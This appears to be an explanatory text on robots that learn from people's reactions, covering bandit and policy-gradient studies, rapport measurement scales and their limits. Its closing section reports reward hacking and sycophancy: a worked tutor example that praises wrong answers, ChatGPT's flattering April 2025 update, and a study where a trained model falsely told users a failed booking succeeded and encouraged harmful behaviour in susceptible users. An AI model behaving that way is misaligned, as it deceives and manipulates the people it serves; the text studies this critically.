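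The researchers ran the experiment with three rewards, collecting about 480 encounters for each. The first counted a satisfaction rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 as a success. The second required the visitor to say goodbye or thank you, and the third required at least two exchanges. For the last two, three of the researchers watched by video and pressed "Success" or "Failure", and the majority decided.

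The robot came to favor different speaking styles under the three rewards. When the reward was based on ratings, it chose normal-speed, detailed speech half the time, although normal-speed, concise speech had the highest success rate by the end. When the reward was a goodbye or a thank you, fast, detailed speech failed in all 8 tries, so the robot nearly stopped using it. But the same style succeeded in 70 of 117 tries when the reward was a second exchange, the highest rate of the six styles. Visitors may ask a second question out of interest, or because the first answer was too fast to follow.

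The study cannot show that learning worked better than choosing styles at random. Song and colleagues ran a random condition, but mostly on holidays, when the mall had different visitors, so they considered the comparison unfair. A policy learned from pooled data also fits the average shopper, so it could not learn that Joel, unlike most people, likes fast speech.

### Adjusting distance and gaze

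Some behaviours, such as how close the robot stands, vary continuously. The robot can learn about these from fewer reactions because similar settings usually have similar effects. If Mara seems uncomfortable with the robot 60 centimetres away, it can infer that she would probably be uncomfortable at 55 centimetres too.

In 2005, Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues proposed a method for adapting a robot's behavior to a person's subtle body signals, and applied it to the humanoid robot Robovie II. It adjusted how close the robot came, how much it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. The method uses policy gradient reinforcement learning, which searches for the direction in which to change these settings. In a common version, the robot tries small random changes to all of them, compares the rewards, and moves each setting in the direction that did better. For example,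 if standing slightly further away with slightly more eye contact goes well several times, the robot moves both settings that way.

The method suits preferences for personal space, which people rarely state and may not be aware of. But the robot uses body signals as both its reward and its only evidence of comfort, and someone who stops shifting about may have relaxed or lost interest. To tell the difference, researchers need to ask people which distance they prefer and compare the adapting robot with one whose settings are fixed.

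### A joke-telling robot

Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, included a non-learning robot. Their learning robot, a Reeti, told three types of jokes, made grimaces and sounds, and combined these. It learned which category a person found funniest, then picked a random item from that category to avoid repeating the same joke. With 108 jokes and 19 grimaces, treating every joke-and-grimace pair as a separate action would have given the robot 2,052 actions to learn about.

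The reward was the average of a smile score and a laughter score, measured from the punchline to the end of the action. The laughter average included only the moments when the software detected laughter, so silence did not lower the score for a short laugh. The fixed window missed some reactions because a few people took a while to understand a joke and laughed after the next one had started.

Twenty-four students each had two sessions of 25 actions, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose its actions at random. Half met the learning robot first. Across both sessions, neither robot was obviously more amusing. When Weber and colleagues compared only the first sessions, with 12 people per robot, the learning robot got significantly more smiles and laughter (p = 0.02), a difference of 0.87 standard deviations.

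They attribute the conflicting results to first impressions. People who started with the learning robot stayed amused when the random one took over, while people who started with the random robot never became as amused. A simpler explanation also fits the results. The 12 people who met the learning robot first may have laughed more easily in general, since they also laughed more when their robot was choosing at random. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but such ratings are a weak check on how often someone laughs. Comparing each person's reactions to the two robots avoids this problem, and that comparison did not favour the learning robot.

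The order of the sessions seems to have affected people's amusement more than the robot's learning did. The proportions Weber and colleagues report imply that about 18 of the 24 people were more amused in their first session, whichever robot they had.

The evidence for the social goal is even weaker. These comparisons measured amusement, which was also the robot's reward, so the result for the first sessions shows at most that the robot got better at producing smiles and laughs. In the questionnaires, people sometimes preferred the random robot, which Weber and colleagues attribute to its greater variety. Asked which version they liked better overall, 54% of people chose the one they had seen last and 25% chose the one they had seen first.

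### A storytelling robot in schools

The strongest of the three trials lasted three months. In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues had a small robot called Tega exchange stories with children aged 4 to 6 who were bilingual or learning English. Once a week, the robot told a story from its library of 81 picture books and asked questions about it, and the child then retold the story.

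Of the 67 children, 22 had a robot that learned which stories to choose for them, 22 had a robot that followed a fixed curriculum, and 23 had no robot. The two robots were otherwise the same, and both, for instance, called the child by name.

Park and colleagues kept the learning problem small. The robot distinguished 20 situations, based on how the child answered questions and how expressive the child's face was. It treated each sentence of a story as an action and sorted sentences into six types, by whether they contained a new word and how difficult the grammar was. The reward was

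$$r = 0.5 \cdot \text{engagement} + 0.5 \cdot \text{learning}$$

with both parts on a scale from −100 to 100. Engagement went up if the child answered a question and if the child's face was more expressive. Learning depended on which of the robot's words and grammar turned up in the retelling. A fairly expressive child who answered would score 75 for engagement. If she also used a new word with suitably difficult grammar, the learning score was 100 and the reward 87.5. If nothing from the story appeared in her retelling, the learning score was −100 and the reward −12.5. The robot therefore could not earn a good reward by being merely entertaining.

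Even so, each child provided only about 423 sentence-level examples over the whole study, or fewer than four for each of the 120 combinations of situation and sentence type. The policies had not settled by the last session. Park and colleagues found that two children's policies agreed on the best type of sentence only 21% of the time, and took this as strong evidence of personalisation. But two policies that picked one of the six types at random would agree about 17% of the time, so much of the difference between children could be noise.

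The learning outcomes are more convincing because a separate test measured them. Before the study, all three groups scored at about chance level on 25 unusual words from the stories. Afterwards, children with the personalised robot got 49% right, compared with 39% for those with the fixed-curriculum robot and 25% for those with no robot. The difference between the two robot groups was about two and a half words per child and statistically significant (p = 0.028).

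Some evidence also suggests that engagement itself improved. Children with the personalised robot leaned forward more during the stories, and their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was higher. Neither measure was part of the reward. However, skin conductance was also higher during the opening chat, when both robots behaved the same way. The children may have been looking forward to a better story, or the groups may have differed from the start.

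It is hard to tell how much the information from the children's faces helped, because the personalised robot also tracked each child's vocabulary and grammar. A robot that tracked only vocabulary and grammar might have taught as many words. Testing this would require a fourth group, in which the robot matched stories to each child's ability without using information about engagement.

### Combining actions with button presses

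The pizza-making robot described by Candon treats everything the person does as evidence of their preferences, instead of relying on faces, so it gets more evidence from each minute. Its model represents these preferences with a set of weights $w$, six for the order of ingredients and two for how many may be on the work surface at once.

Each piece of feedback divides the possible actions into accepted ones, $f^+$, and rejected ones, $f^-$. If the person adds cheese, the model counts adding cheese as accepted and everything else they could have added as rejected. If they press approve after the robot fetches sauce, fetching sauce is accepted and the robot's other options are rejected. Pressing disapprove does the reverse. The software then looks for the weights that make all of this feedback most likely, where each piece has probability

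$$P(f^+ \mid w) = \frac{\sum_{a \in f^+} e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a \in f^+ \cup f^-} e^{\beta R(a)}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the reward of an action under the weights, for whoever took it, and $\beta$ again stands for the person's consistency.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether Mara wants cheese first or sauce first. There are three ingredients. The one she wants has a value of 1, the others have a value of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The robot fetches sauce and she presses disapprove, which is 1.9 times as likely if she wants cheese first as if she wants sauce first. She then adds cheese, which is 2.7 times as likely if she wants cheese first. The first ratio is lower because her disapproval is evidence against sauce but doesn't show which other ingredient she wants. Together, the two clues favour cheese by about 5 to 1.

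In simulations of ten pizzas, the average error in the weights was 0.15 when the robot learned from both actions and buttons, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The error rose when the robot's assumption about how consistent people were was wrong. With the real participants, who made three pizzas each, a robot that learned from buttons alone would have gone against people's preferences in 47% of its choices, more than with actions alone or with both. The software learned from recordings afterwards, so no participant worked with a robot that had adapted to them.

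Real people also press buttons less often than the simulated ones did. In an earlier experiment that Candon describes, people gave feedback sooner and more often when the robot reminded them just before its behaviour changed. Candon (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback*, proposes using people's faces to time such requests. If the robot brings an ingredient expecting a smile and the person keeps glancing at the recipe, that might be a good moment to ask. The robot could also use faces to weigh the answer, since a disapproving press with an eye-roll probably means more than a hesitant one. This seems a sensible use of ambiguous reactions, because a robot that misread a glance would ask one unnecessary question instead of learning the wrong lesson.

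### Language models as a starting point

Training on many descriptions of how people behave gives a language model a strong prior, so it can guess that someone holding up a shampoo bottle wants to know about it without first seeing twenty reactions. In mid-2025, *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots* still described language-model robots as lacking the skill to use what people show as well as what they say. Researchers have since started to add it.

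*Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026) found that nonverbal behaviour, such as waving or showing an item, had prompted 15.3% of a teleoperated shop robot's utterances over six days. A system that processes only speech would miss these cues. The researchers built software that recognises them on video and passes them to a language model, which chooses what the robot says. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and Tsai (2025) studied how hidden operators decided when a robot should approach people in a university café. In the resulting system, a larger model examines the video only after simple detectors pick up a glance or a step towards the robot.

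Both systems react to people, but neither learns from how people respond to its choices. If Joel dislikes being approached, the robot will approach him again the next time he glances at it.

Recent trials comparing adaptive robots with fixed ones suggest that people do not always prefer adaptation. In a very small pilot of an exercise robot, *StretchBot* (2026), people rated the adaptive version as more adaptable than a scripted one (3.67 against 1.67), but trusted it less (2.67 against 3.33) and found it slightly less natural. Some users of the assistive robots in *Control Without Control* (2026) also preferred a non-adaptive version because it was consistent. Among those who liked the adaptive version, one praised it for being faster and another for moving more slowly, which is what adaptation should produce if their preferences differed.

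The clearest recent preference for an adaptive robot comes from *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), in which 32 people painted alongside a robot for seven rounds with each of four systems. They preferred the systems that learned where each person moved and kept the robot out of the way. A person's position is much easier to interpret than a smile, and it was measured many times in each round.

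### Adapting over weeks

More meetings give the robot more data, but old data can become misleading. People react strongly to a robot partly because it is new. Tega's measure of expressiveness compared each child with their own first session, so a child who got used to the robot would produce lower rewards in later weeks, even if the stories suited them better. Comparing each child with their own recent sessions would correct for this but would also hide a real loss of interest.

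Preferences can change too, as Mara and Joel settle into their jobs. Song and colleagues describe a standard remedy, a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, although they did not use it for their main results:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \lambda\beta + (1 - r)$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reaction from twenty questions ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. But the total weight of the evidence can never settle above the equivalent of 20 new reactions, so the robot stays about as uncertain as it was after its first conversation. If it forgets more slowly, its estimates are better but it takes longer to detect a change.

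To use any of this, the robot has to recognise Mara and keep a record of her. The record can include numbers, such as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each kind of question or her usual pitch. Tega kept a list of the words each child knew. The record can also include episodic memories of shared events, such as what Mara said last week about her sister's wedding. Language models do not keep these memories between sessions, as *Not Forgotten* (2026) points out, so other software has to store them and put the relevant ones back into the prompt.

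People notice when a robot remembers them. In *M2HRI* (2026), 15 participants compared robots with and without long-term memory. Memory raised their ratings of how aware the robots were of their preferences by 3.3 standard deviations, and their ratings of how natural the interaction felt by a smaller but still respectable 0.8. The naturalness ratings are more relevant to the social goal, since the awareness ratings are close to a check that the memory worked.

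Being remembered may also bother people. *Not Forgotten* therefore measures both how disturbing and how sociable a robot with memory seems, using a comparison by 43 people who watched videos of it. The robot in the videos remembers somebody else, though, so the viewers miss an important part of the experience.

How a robot should behave also depends on how long it has been interacting with someone. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (2026), a systematic review, describes longitudinal research in which robots first gave generic apologies, then acknowledged the person's feelings when apologising as the relationship developed. The right response to Joel's frown may therefore be different in the tenth week than in the first, even if his preferences haven't changed.

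When Mara and Joel share a table, the robot would need a record of how they behave together as well as a record for each of them. Mara may be happy to talk about the wedding when she is alone with the robot but dislike having it mentioned in front of a colleague. The robot can add to the joint record only when both are there.

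## Measuring rapport and other social success

A robot with a joint record of Mara and Joel still needs a way to tell whether they are getting on better. As with the joke-telling robot, the laughs and smiles it already treats as rewards are not enough to show this. Researchers need a separate measure of rapport, so they must first decide what rapport consists of.

The three classic components of rapport, mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination, come from Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (1990), which proposed that the weight of each changes as a relationship develops. Hayashi and colleagues note that positivity matters a lot when people have just met and less as they become close. A measure that relies heavily on smiles may therefore suit Mara and Joel's first week but not their second year.

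### Attention, positivity and coordination

Software can estimate from gaze how attentive two people are to each other. Suppose Mara looks at Joel 60% of the time and he looks at her 50% of the time. If they did this independently, their eyes would meet 30% of the time. If a camera records eye contact 40% of the time, the extra 10 percentage points suggest that each is responding to the other. More eye contact does not always mean more rapport, though, since people also stare at each other during arguments.

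Positivity is easier to measure, for example by the share of time someone smiles or the number of warm remarks they make, but a simple measure of smiling would include polite and frustrated smiles.

Coordination is about timing. People often respond to each other after a short delay, so software compares one person's movements with the other's a little later:

$$r(k) = \text{corr}(x_t,\; y_{t+k})$$

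Here $x_t$ is Mara's head movement at time $t$, $y_{t+k}$ is Joel's movement $k$ seconds later, and $r(k)$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose that in a 12-second clip Mara nods at seconds 2, 5 and 9, and Joel nods at seconds 3, 6 and 10. The correlation is −0.33 with no lag, because they never nod at the same time, and 1 with a lag of one second.

Software that measures how closely two people's movements are coordinated usually tries many time lags and keeps the highest correlation, which tends to be above zero even for two people who have never met. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the calculation on shuffled pairs, which match one person's movements with those of people from other conversations. If the real pair's highest correlation is 0.35 and the shuffled pairs average 0.30, most of the apparent coordination is chance. If a fifth of the shuffled pairs score above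 0.35, there is little evidence of any coordination.

A robot at the table complicates this test. If its joke makes Mara and her partner laugh, their movements will correlate even if they are ignoring each other. A fairer comparison would match Mara with people from other pairs who heard the same joke at the same moment.

*Coordinated movement and rapport in teacher-student interactions* used a related control with human raters. Some clips combined recordings of a teacher and a student from different moments, so the two only appeared to be interacting. Raters saw significantly more synchrony in the real clips. Pairs whose movements looked more synchronised also reported more rapport, even after the analysis accounted for how friendly each person seemed.

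More synchrony does not always mean more rapport, however. Reverdy, Silem and Cassell (2026), in *Validation of a Multi-level Self-Report Rapport Scale*, recorded groups of four French-speaking strangers planning a festival and a trip. In the 16 groups with processed recordings, people reported less rapport with partners whose pitch rose and fell in step with their own. Reverdy and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of psychotherapy that also linked pitch synchrony to a weaker relationship. Including synchrony did not improve predictions of rapport over a baseline without it in groups left out of the analysis. Rewarding a robot for increasing pitch synchrony might therefore not increase rapport.

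### The Connection-Coordination Rapport Scale

Researchers can also ask people about rapport directly, but some earlier questionnaires were hard to use for this. One asked people whether they would want to stay with a robot until death if it had been with them since birth, a question that doesn't suit a robot at a shop entrance. In *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale*, Lin, Dinner and colleagues (2025) aimed to write items general enough for any robot.

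They collected terms from dictionaries, earlier research and 51 members of the public, and narrowed them to 27 candidates. Then 288 people each watched one of four short videos of a person with a robot, such as a table tennis game or an argument, and rated how much they agreed that each quality was present, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

Lin and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to rate alike. They named the two resulting groups Connection and Coordination. They dropped items that did not clearly belong to one group, including "trust", "enjoyment" and "harmony", although all three sound like parts of rapport. They later removed "deep conversation" because it does not apply to robots that cannot speak.

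The final scale has 12 items for Connection, such as warmth, empathy and liking each other, and six for Coordination, such as focus, smooth flow and equal participation. Positivity falls under Connection, and the Coordination factor combines attentiveness and coordination, which Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal treated as separate.

Researchers score the scale by averaging each factor separately and then averaging the two results. Each Coordination item therefore counts twice as much as each Connection item. If Mara gives every Connection item a 4 and every Coordination item a 2, her score is 3, whereas a plain average of all 18 ratings would be 3.3.

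An eight-item short form followed in 2026. Its items cover connection, getting along, empathy and respect for the first factor, and coordination, engagement, smooth flow and attentiveness for the second, according to the scale's web page, the University of Chicago's *Full-Length 18-Item CCR Scale*. Unlike the full scale, the short form has no items that name positivity or warmth.

The two factors may partly reflect the videos Lin and colleagues chose, since a robot can play table tennis smoothly without any warmth. But the same structure fitted reasonably well when 201 other people rated four new videos, though one of four measures of fit missed the usual threshold. The scale also put the new videos in the same order as viewers' own average ranking of rapport. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with scores on an older scale for virtual agents, and predicted the rankings slightly better than the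 older scale did.

Those raters were observers. To test the scale with participants, Lin and colleagues had 44 museum visitors tell a robot about a personal problem. For half of them, a hidden operator made the robot nod and give a sympathetic reply. For the other half, the robot only told them to go on to the next part. Visitors rated rapport at 3.44 with the responsive robot and 2.37 with the unresponsive one. The gap was larger for Connection (3.36 against 1.95) than for Coordination (3.52 against 2.80), probably because even the unresponsive robot took its turns promptly.

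*Connection-Coordination Rapport Scale* (2025), an entry in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, gives the scale 100% on a checklist of good practice in developing questionnaires. This score covers how Lin and colleagues built the scale, and some doubts remain. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items, was at least 0.95 in all three studies. Values this high show that the items are closely related, but people may also be forming one general impression and applying it to every item.

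A more basic limitation for Mara and Joel is that Lin and colleagues tested the scale only on rapport between one person and one robot, in short interactions. A robot trained on such scores could learn to make both Mara and Joel like it while they hardly spoke to each other.

### Rating rapport in a drugstore

*Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* tests whether software can predict scores on the eight-item scale. The robot was a small Sota, like the one at the discussion table, and a hidden person operated it in what is called a Wizard of Oz study. Customers could walk up and leave whenever they liked.

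The researchers kept 62 of the 131 recorded sessions. They excluded sessions with preschool children, sessions with fewer than two customer utterances, and groups of four or more, who often talked among themselves. This left 97 people with usable speech, 69 of them in groups of two or three. Customers who ignored the robot completely are missing from the data, so the models had few examples of the clearest failures.

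Three third-party raters (people who did not take part) watched the videos and rated the rapport each customer seemed to feel towards the robot. One was a professional service worker. All three trained with example videos and agreed in advance with the researchers on the behaviour that should count towards each item.

The average of the three raters' scores had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A single rater's reliability would be about 0.65 by a standard formula, so using three raters improved it considerably. The agreed criteria probably improved it too, but they also mean that part of the agreement comes from following the same instructions. Scores ranged from 1.38 to 4.88, with an average of 3.72.

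### Correlation and concordance

A prediction can rank people perfectly and still be wrong about all of them. Suppose three customers have true scores of 2, 3 and 4, and three programs predict them as follows:

| Program | Predictions | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one point too high | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Half the true spread | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Both errors | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

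The last column is the concordance correlation coefficient, which the drugstore study uses as its main measure:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the averages of the predictions and the true scores, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. For the first program, both variances and the covariance are 0.67 and the averages differ by 1, so the coefficient is $1.33/(1.33 + 1) = 0.57$. The coefficient equals 1 only if every prediction is exactly right, and it is 0 for a program that predicts the same value for everyone.

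How much these errors matter depends on the reward. If the robot receives one score at the end of each conversation, adding a point to every score does not change which behaviour earns the most. If it receives a score after every turn, it gets an extra point for each additional turn, so it could gain by keeping people talking. When rapport is only one part of the reward, predictions with too little spread give it too little influence. Halving the spread halves the influence of rapport relative to other parts, such as a penalty for interrupting.

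### What the models could predict

The researchers gave large language models the rating instructions, including the agreed behavioural criteria, and had them score each customer without any training on the drugstore data. They also trained smaller models on the human ratings, using embeddings of the text, audio or video, and tested them only on sessions that were not in the training data.

| Model | Average error | Correlation | Concordance |
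|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, transcript only | 0.634 | 0.665 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, transcript, audio and video | 0.549 | 0.625 | 0.618 |
| Trained text model | 0.633 | 0.327 | 0.281 |
| Trained audio model | 0.616 | 0.464 | 0.460 |
| Trained video model | 0.666 | 0.331 | 0.310 |
| Average of the three trained models | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.444 |
| Gemini transcript score averaged with trained audio and video | 0.471 | 0.717 | 0.656 |

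Given only the transcript, Gemini reached a concordance of 0.580, compared with 0.555 for GPT-5.4 and 0.477 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did better on Connection (0.614) than on Coordination (0.473), which makes sense because a transcript records warm words but not the length of pauses.

Combining Gemini's transcript score with the trained audio and video models raised concordance to 0.656. The audio and video models accounted for about another 7% of the variation in ratings, so they captured information that was not in the words. Even a weak model can improve a combination if its errors differ from those of the other models.

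The average errors are less impressive. The study compares them with random guessing, which was off by 0.90 points. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, guessing the average of 3.72 for everyone would be off by only about 0.64, almost the same as Gemini with the transcript. The best combination was off by about a quarter less. Gemini could identify which customers had more rapport with the robot, but its scores for individuals were often far off.

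Group size affected the trained video model most. Its concordance was 0.503 for customers on their own, 0.286 for pairs and 0.043 for groups of three. Other people moving in the picture may have caused errors, although the software was meant to focus on one customer at a time. Gemini's transcript score reached 0.721 in groups of three, but only 13 people were in such groups, so both models' scores for them are uncertain. If the fall in the video model's accuracy is real, it would be a problem for robots that have to track two people at once.

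It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to a robot that speaks for itself, because, as the researchers note, the ratings may partly reflect the human operator's social skills.

### Observers and the people involved

The drugstore models predict observers' judgments, and no one asked the customers for their own. Reverdy and colleagues cite studies in which observers' ratings of rapport agreed poorly with participants' ratings. Neither group's ratings are necessarily right. Participants know how they felt, but their memory of a conversation depends heavily on how it began and ended. Although observers can watch the whole recording, they can judge only from what people show.

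Self-reports seem harder for models to predict than observers' ratings. Hayashi and colleagues used facial expressions and personality questionnaires to predict how friends talking online rated their own rapport. The best correlation was 0.38, and concordance was only 0.21. The drugstore study also used newer models and covered a wider range of interactions, from walking away to cheerful chat, so the two studies differ in more than who gave the ratings.

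Hayashi and colleagues also found that their model's predictions from faces alone correlated at 0.41 with the part of a rating that was specific to the pair, compared with 0.20 for the rater's generosity and −0.01 for the partner's general popularity. This is encouraging for Mara and Joel's robot because the part specific to the pair is the one a robot has the best chance of changing.

Partners may also disagree with each other. In the groups of four, Reverdy and colleagues compared partners' ratings across 180 pairs and found a correlation of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Most people gave high ratings, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but the result is still a reason not to ask only Mara and assume that Joel agrees.

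People's ratings of their whole group depended on both their best and their worst relationship in it, so group rapport was not simply the average of rapport across pairs. If a third colleague joins the table, the robot could improve rapport in most of the pairs and still leave someone feeling that the group does not work.

### What people say and what they do

Behaviour offers another check on ratings. Three recent experiments, along with the museum study by Lin and colleagues, measured both.

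In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), Pineda, Brown and Huang had 58 people build a structure from pipes with an industrial robot arm. The arm also made small talk with half of them. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), Pineda, Mishra and colleagues had 50 people sort pipe fittings beside a robot arm. The arm chatted with everyone but told half of them much more about itself, including invented conversations with other people.

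Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, analysed conversations in which 60 people answered nine increasingly personal questions from a Furhat robot. One version of the robot only asked the questions. A second also said things like "oh no" or "oh wow" while people were speaking. A third did both and then reflected back what the person had said, a technique called active listening.

| What the robot did | What increased | What did not change significantly |
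|---|---|---|
| Nodded and replied personally (Lin and colleagues) | Reported rapport, desire for the robot's company, approach behaviour such as leaning in | Self-disclosure |
| Made small talk | Reported rapport, time on the task, facial expressiveness | Wish to keep working with the robot, boredom |
| Listened actively, compared with only asking questions (Tran and colleagues) | Feeling of being listened to, amount people said, facial expressiveness | Closeness, perceived empathy |
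| Said less about itself | People's self-disclosure, reported coordination | Reported connection, words spoken, number of turns |

Ratings and behaviour agreed best when the robots differed a lot, such as when one made conversation and the other did not. Even then, time spent with a robot was an ambiguous sign. People took longer with the robot arm that made small talk because they spent more time idle, while their working time was about the same. Nineteen of the 29 kept chatting after they had asked for the last pipe. Some were enjoying themselves, but one participant felt bad about stopping the robot, and another wanted to finish and could not explain afterwards why they had kept talking. A robot rewarded for long conversations would be rewarded for these reluctant ones as well as the enjoyable ones.

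Facial expressiveness was misleading in a different way. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, the short reactions alone raised the median expressiveness score from 17 to 44 out of 100, about as high as with active listening. But the robot that only asked questions was rated 2.45 out of 4 on average for how well it listened, and the short reactions raised this only to 2.60, compared with 3.40 for active listening. Rewarding expressiveness would therefore not teach the robot to prefer the replies that made people feel heard.

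Self-disclosure is a plausible sign of rapport because people usually tell friends more than they tell strangers. But in the museum, reported rapport rose by more than a point while disclosure hardly changed. Disclosure of information and feelings trended slightly upward with active listening, but the three groups did not differ significantly in a direct comparison.

People disclosed less to the robot that talked more about itself. One participant stopped sharing for fear that it would tell another worker what they had said. Mara might likewise like Joel but keep quiet about her sister's wedding because there is a microphone on the table. Word counts would not have revealed the problem in the sorting experiment, since people spoke about as much to both robots. The difference in reported coordination is less certain than it looks, because an automatic procedure selected the other variables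 in the statistical model behind it, which tends to make results look more significant than they are.

None of the four experiments measured whether people came back, because each consisted of a single session. The closest substitute was people's stated wish to keep working with the pipe-building robot. Small talk did not significantly increase that wish, though it did increase reported rapport. Return visits would be better evidence that a relationship lasts, but people also return for other reasons. They go back to a drugstore because they need toothpaste, and Mara and Joel may return to the table because it is the only one in the office.

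### From a measure to a reward

A measure can be good enough to compare two robots in a study and still be a poor reward, because a reward has to be valid for the person concerned. Here, it has to reflect how Mara and Joel each feel about the other. The drugstore score doesn't do this because it measures observers' impressions of rapport with the robot. The questionnaire by Reverdy and colleagues is closer, since people answer questions about each partner as well as the group. Designers could collect a few such ratings from both colleagues and check the software's estimates against each person's ratings separately, because a robot trained on estimates that matched only Mara's ratings would learn to please Mara.

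The measure also has to respond to what the robot does. A concordance of 0.656 doesn't establish this, because much of the variation between customers may come from how friendly or hurried they were when they arrived. A model could predict the ratings well by recognising friendly customers, but the robot couldn't use those scores to learn which of its remarks had helped. Researchers could test this by having the operator switch at random between two ways of speaking and checking whether the estimated scores change along with people's ratings.

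Small improvements in rapport would be hard to detect. The drugstore ratings had a standard deviation of 0.80. If one kind of question raised rapport by 0.2 points, researchers would need about 250 people for each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The museum study needed far fewer because its two robots' ratings differed by more than a point. Comparing the same people's reactions to both kinds of question would help, but automatic estimates of rapport would add error.

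Finally, the robot should not be able to raise the measure without improving rapport. A measure that looks reasonable can fail this test once a robot starts training on it. Before training, designers could look for easy ways to raise the score, such as saying "oh wow" in every pause or refusing to let a conversation end, and reject the measure if any of these work. They could also keep one measure out of the reward as a check. If the robot trains on estimates from voices and faces, for example, the check could be Mara and Joel's private ratings of each other, as long as nobody later uses those ratings for training.

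## What goes wrong when reactions become the target

Mara and Joel's private ratings are a good check on a robot trained on smiles, because it will learn whatever produces them, whether that is a well-chosen question or flattery. The robot might tell Mara that a confusing presentation was excellent, or avoid telling Joel that he has been sending his reports to the wrong person. If either of them came to it for reassurance, it could learn to keep them coming back.

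Better sensors would not prevent this. A robot that mistakes a frustrated smile for a happy one has made a measurement error, but when it flatters Joel, his smile is real and the software measures it correctly. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Sycophancy is reward hacking by telling people what they want to hear.

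### A tutor that corrects mistakes

Suppose a robot tutor receives a reward of +1 when a learner smiles after its reply and −1 when she frowns. The learner adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. If the tutor shows her why this is wrong, she frowns, then solves the next four problems correctly and smiles each time, for a total reward of 3. If the tutor praises her instead, she smiles, then repeats the mistake on the next four problems and smiles each time it praises her, for a total of 5. Praising her mistakes produces more reward, even though she would probably do worse on a test a week later.

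| Tutor's response | First problem | Next four problems | Total reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises every answer | +1 | +4 | 5 | 20% |
| Corrects the mistake | −1 | +4 | 3 | 80% |

A robot tutor rewarded for a learner's positive facial reactions earns more by praising every answer than by correcting mistakes, even when the reward is added up over the whole lesson. Her face would reveal the problem only if she found out that her answers were wrong, and she depends on the tutor to tell her.

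The designer could add the test score to the reward with a weight $w$. If the test comes $k$ steps later and the discount factor is $\gamma$, correcting the mistake earns more when

$$0.6\,w\,\gamma^k > 2$$

Here 0.6 is the difference in test scores and 2 is the reward lost by correcting the answer on the first problem. Without discounting, any weight above 3.3 is enough. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a test 50 steps later, the weight has to exceed 43. A designer who chose a weight of 10 would still get a tutor that praises wrong answers, even though the reward includes learning.

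Being honest does not always lose the tutor this many points. If the tutor found a kinder way to correct her that lost only half a point, a weight of 11 would be enough.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

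The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but may not have been the main cause.

An invented example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 and a flattering reply 0, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on ratings, the honest reply scores 0.88 overall and the flattering one 0.18. With 70%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.63 to 0.58, although the primary scores and user ratings are unchanged.

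OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing problems with those ratings.

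### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced more extreme behaviour in simulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on ratings from other language models simulating users. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then held the next conversations.

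In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all. In another setting, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. Before training, it had almost never done either.

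Williams and colleagues then made only a few of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice, using cues in their background information to tell them apart.

A simplified calculation shows why targeting susceptible users increases the reward. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate harmful encouragement +1 and good advice −1, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice produces an average rating of 0.96. Giving the susceptible users harmful encouragement and everyone else good advice raises the average to 1. The gain is small, but the reward includes no penalty to offset it.

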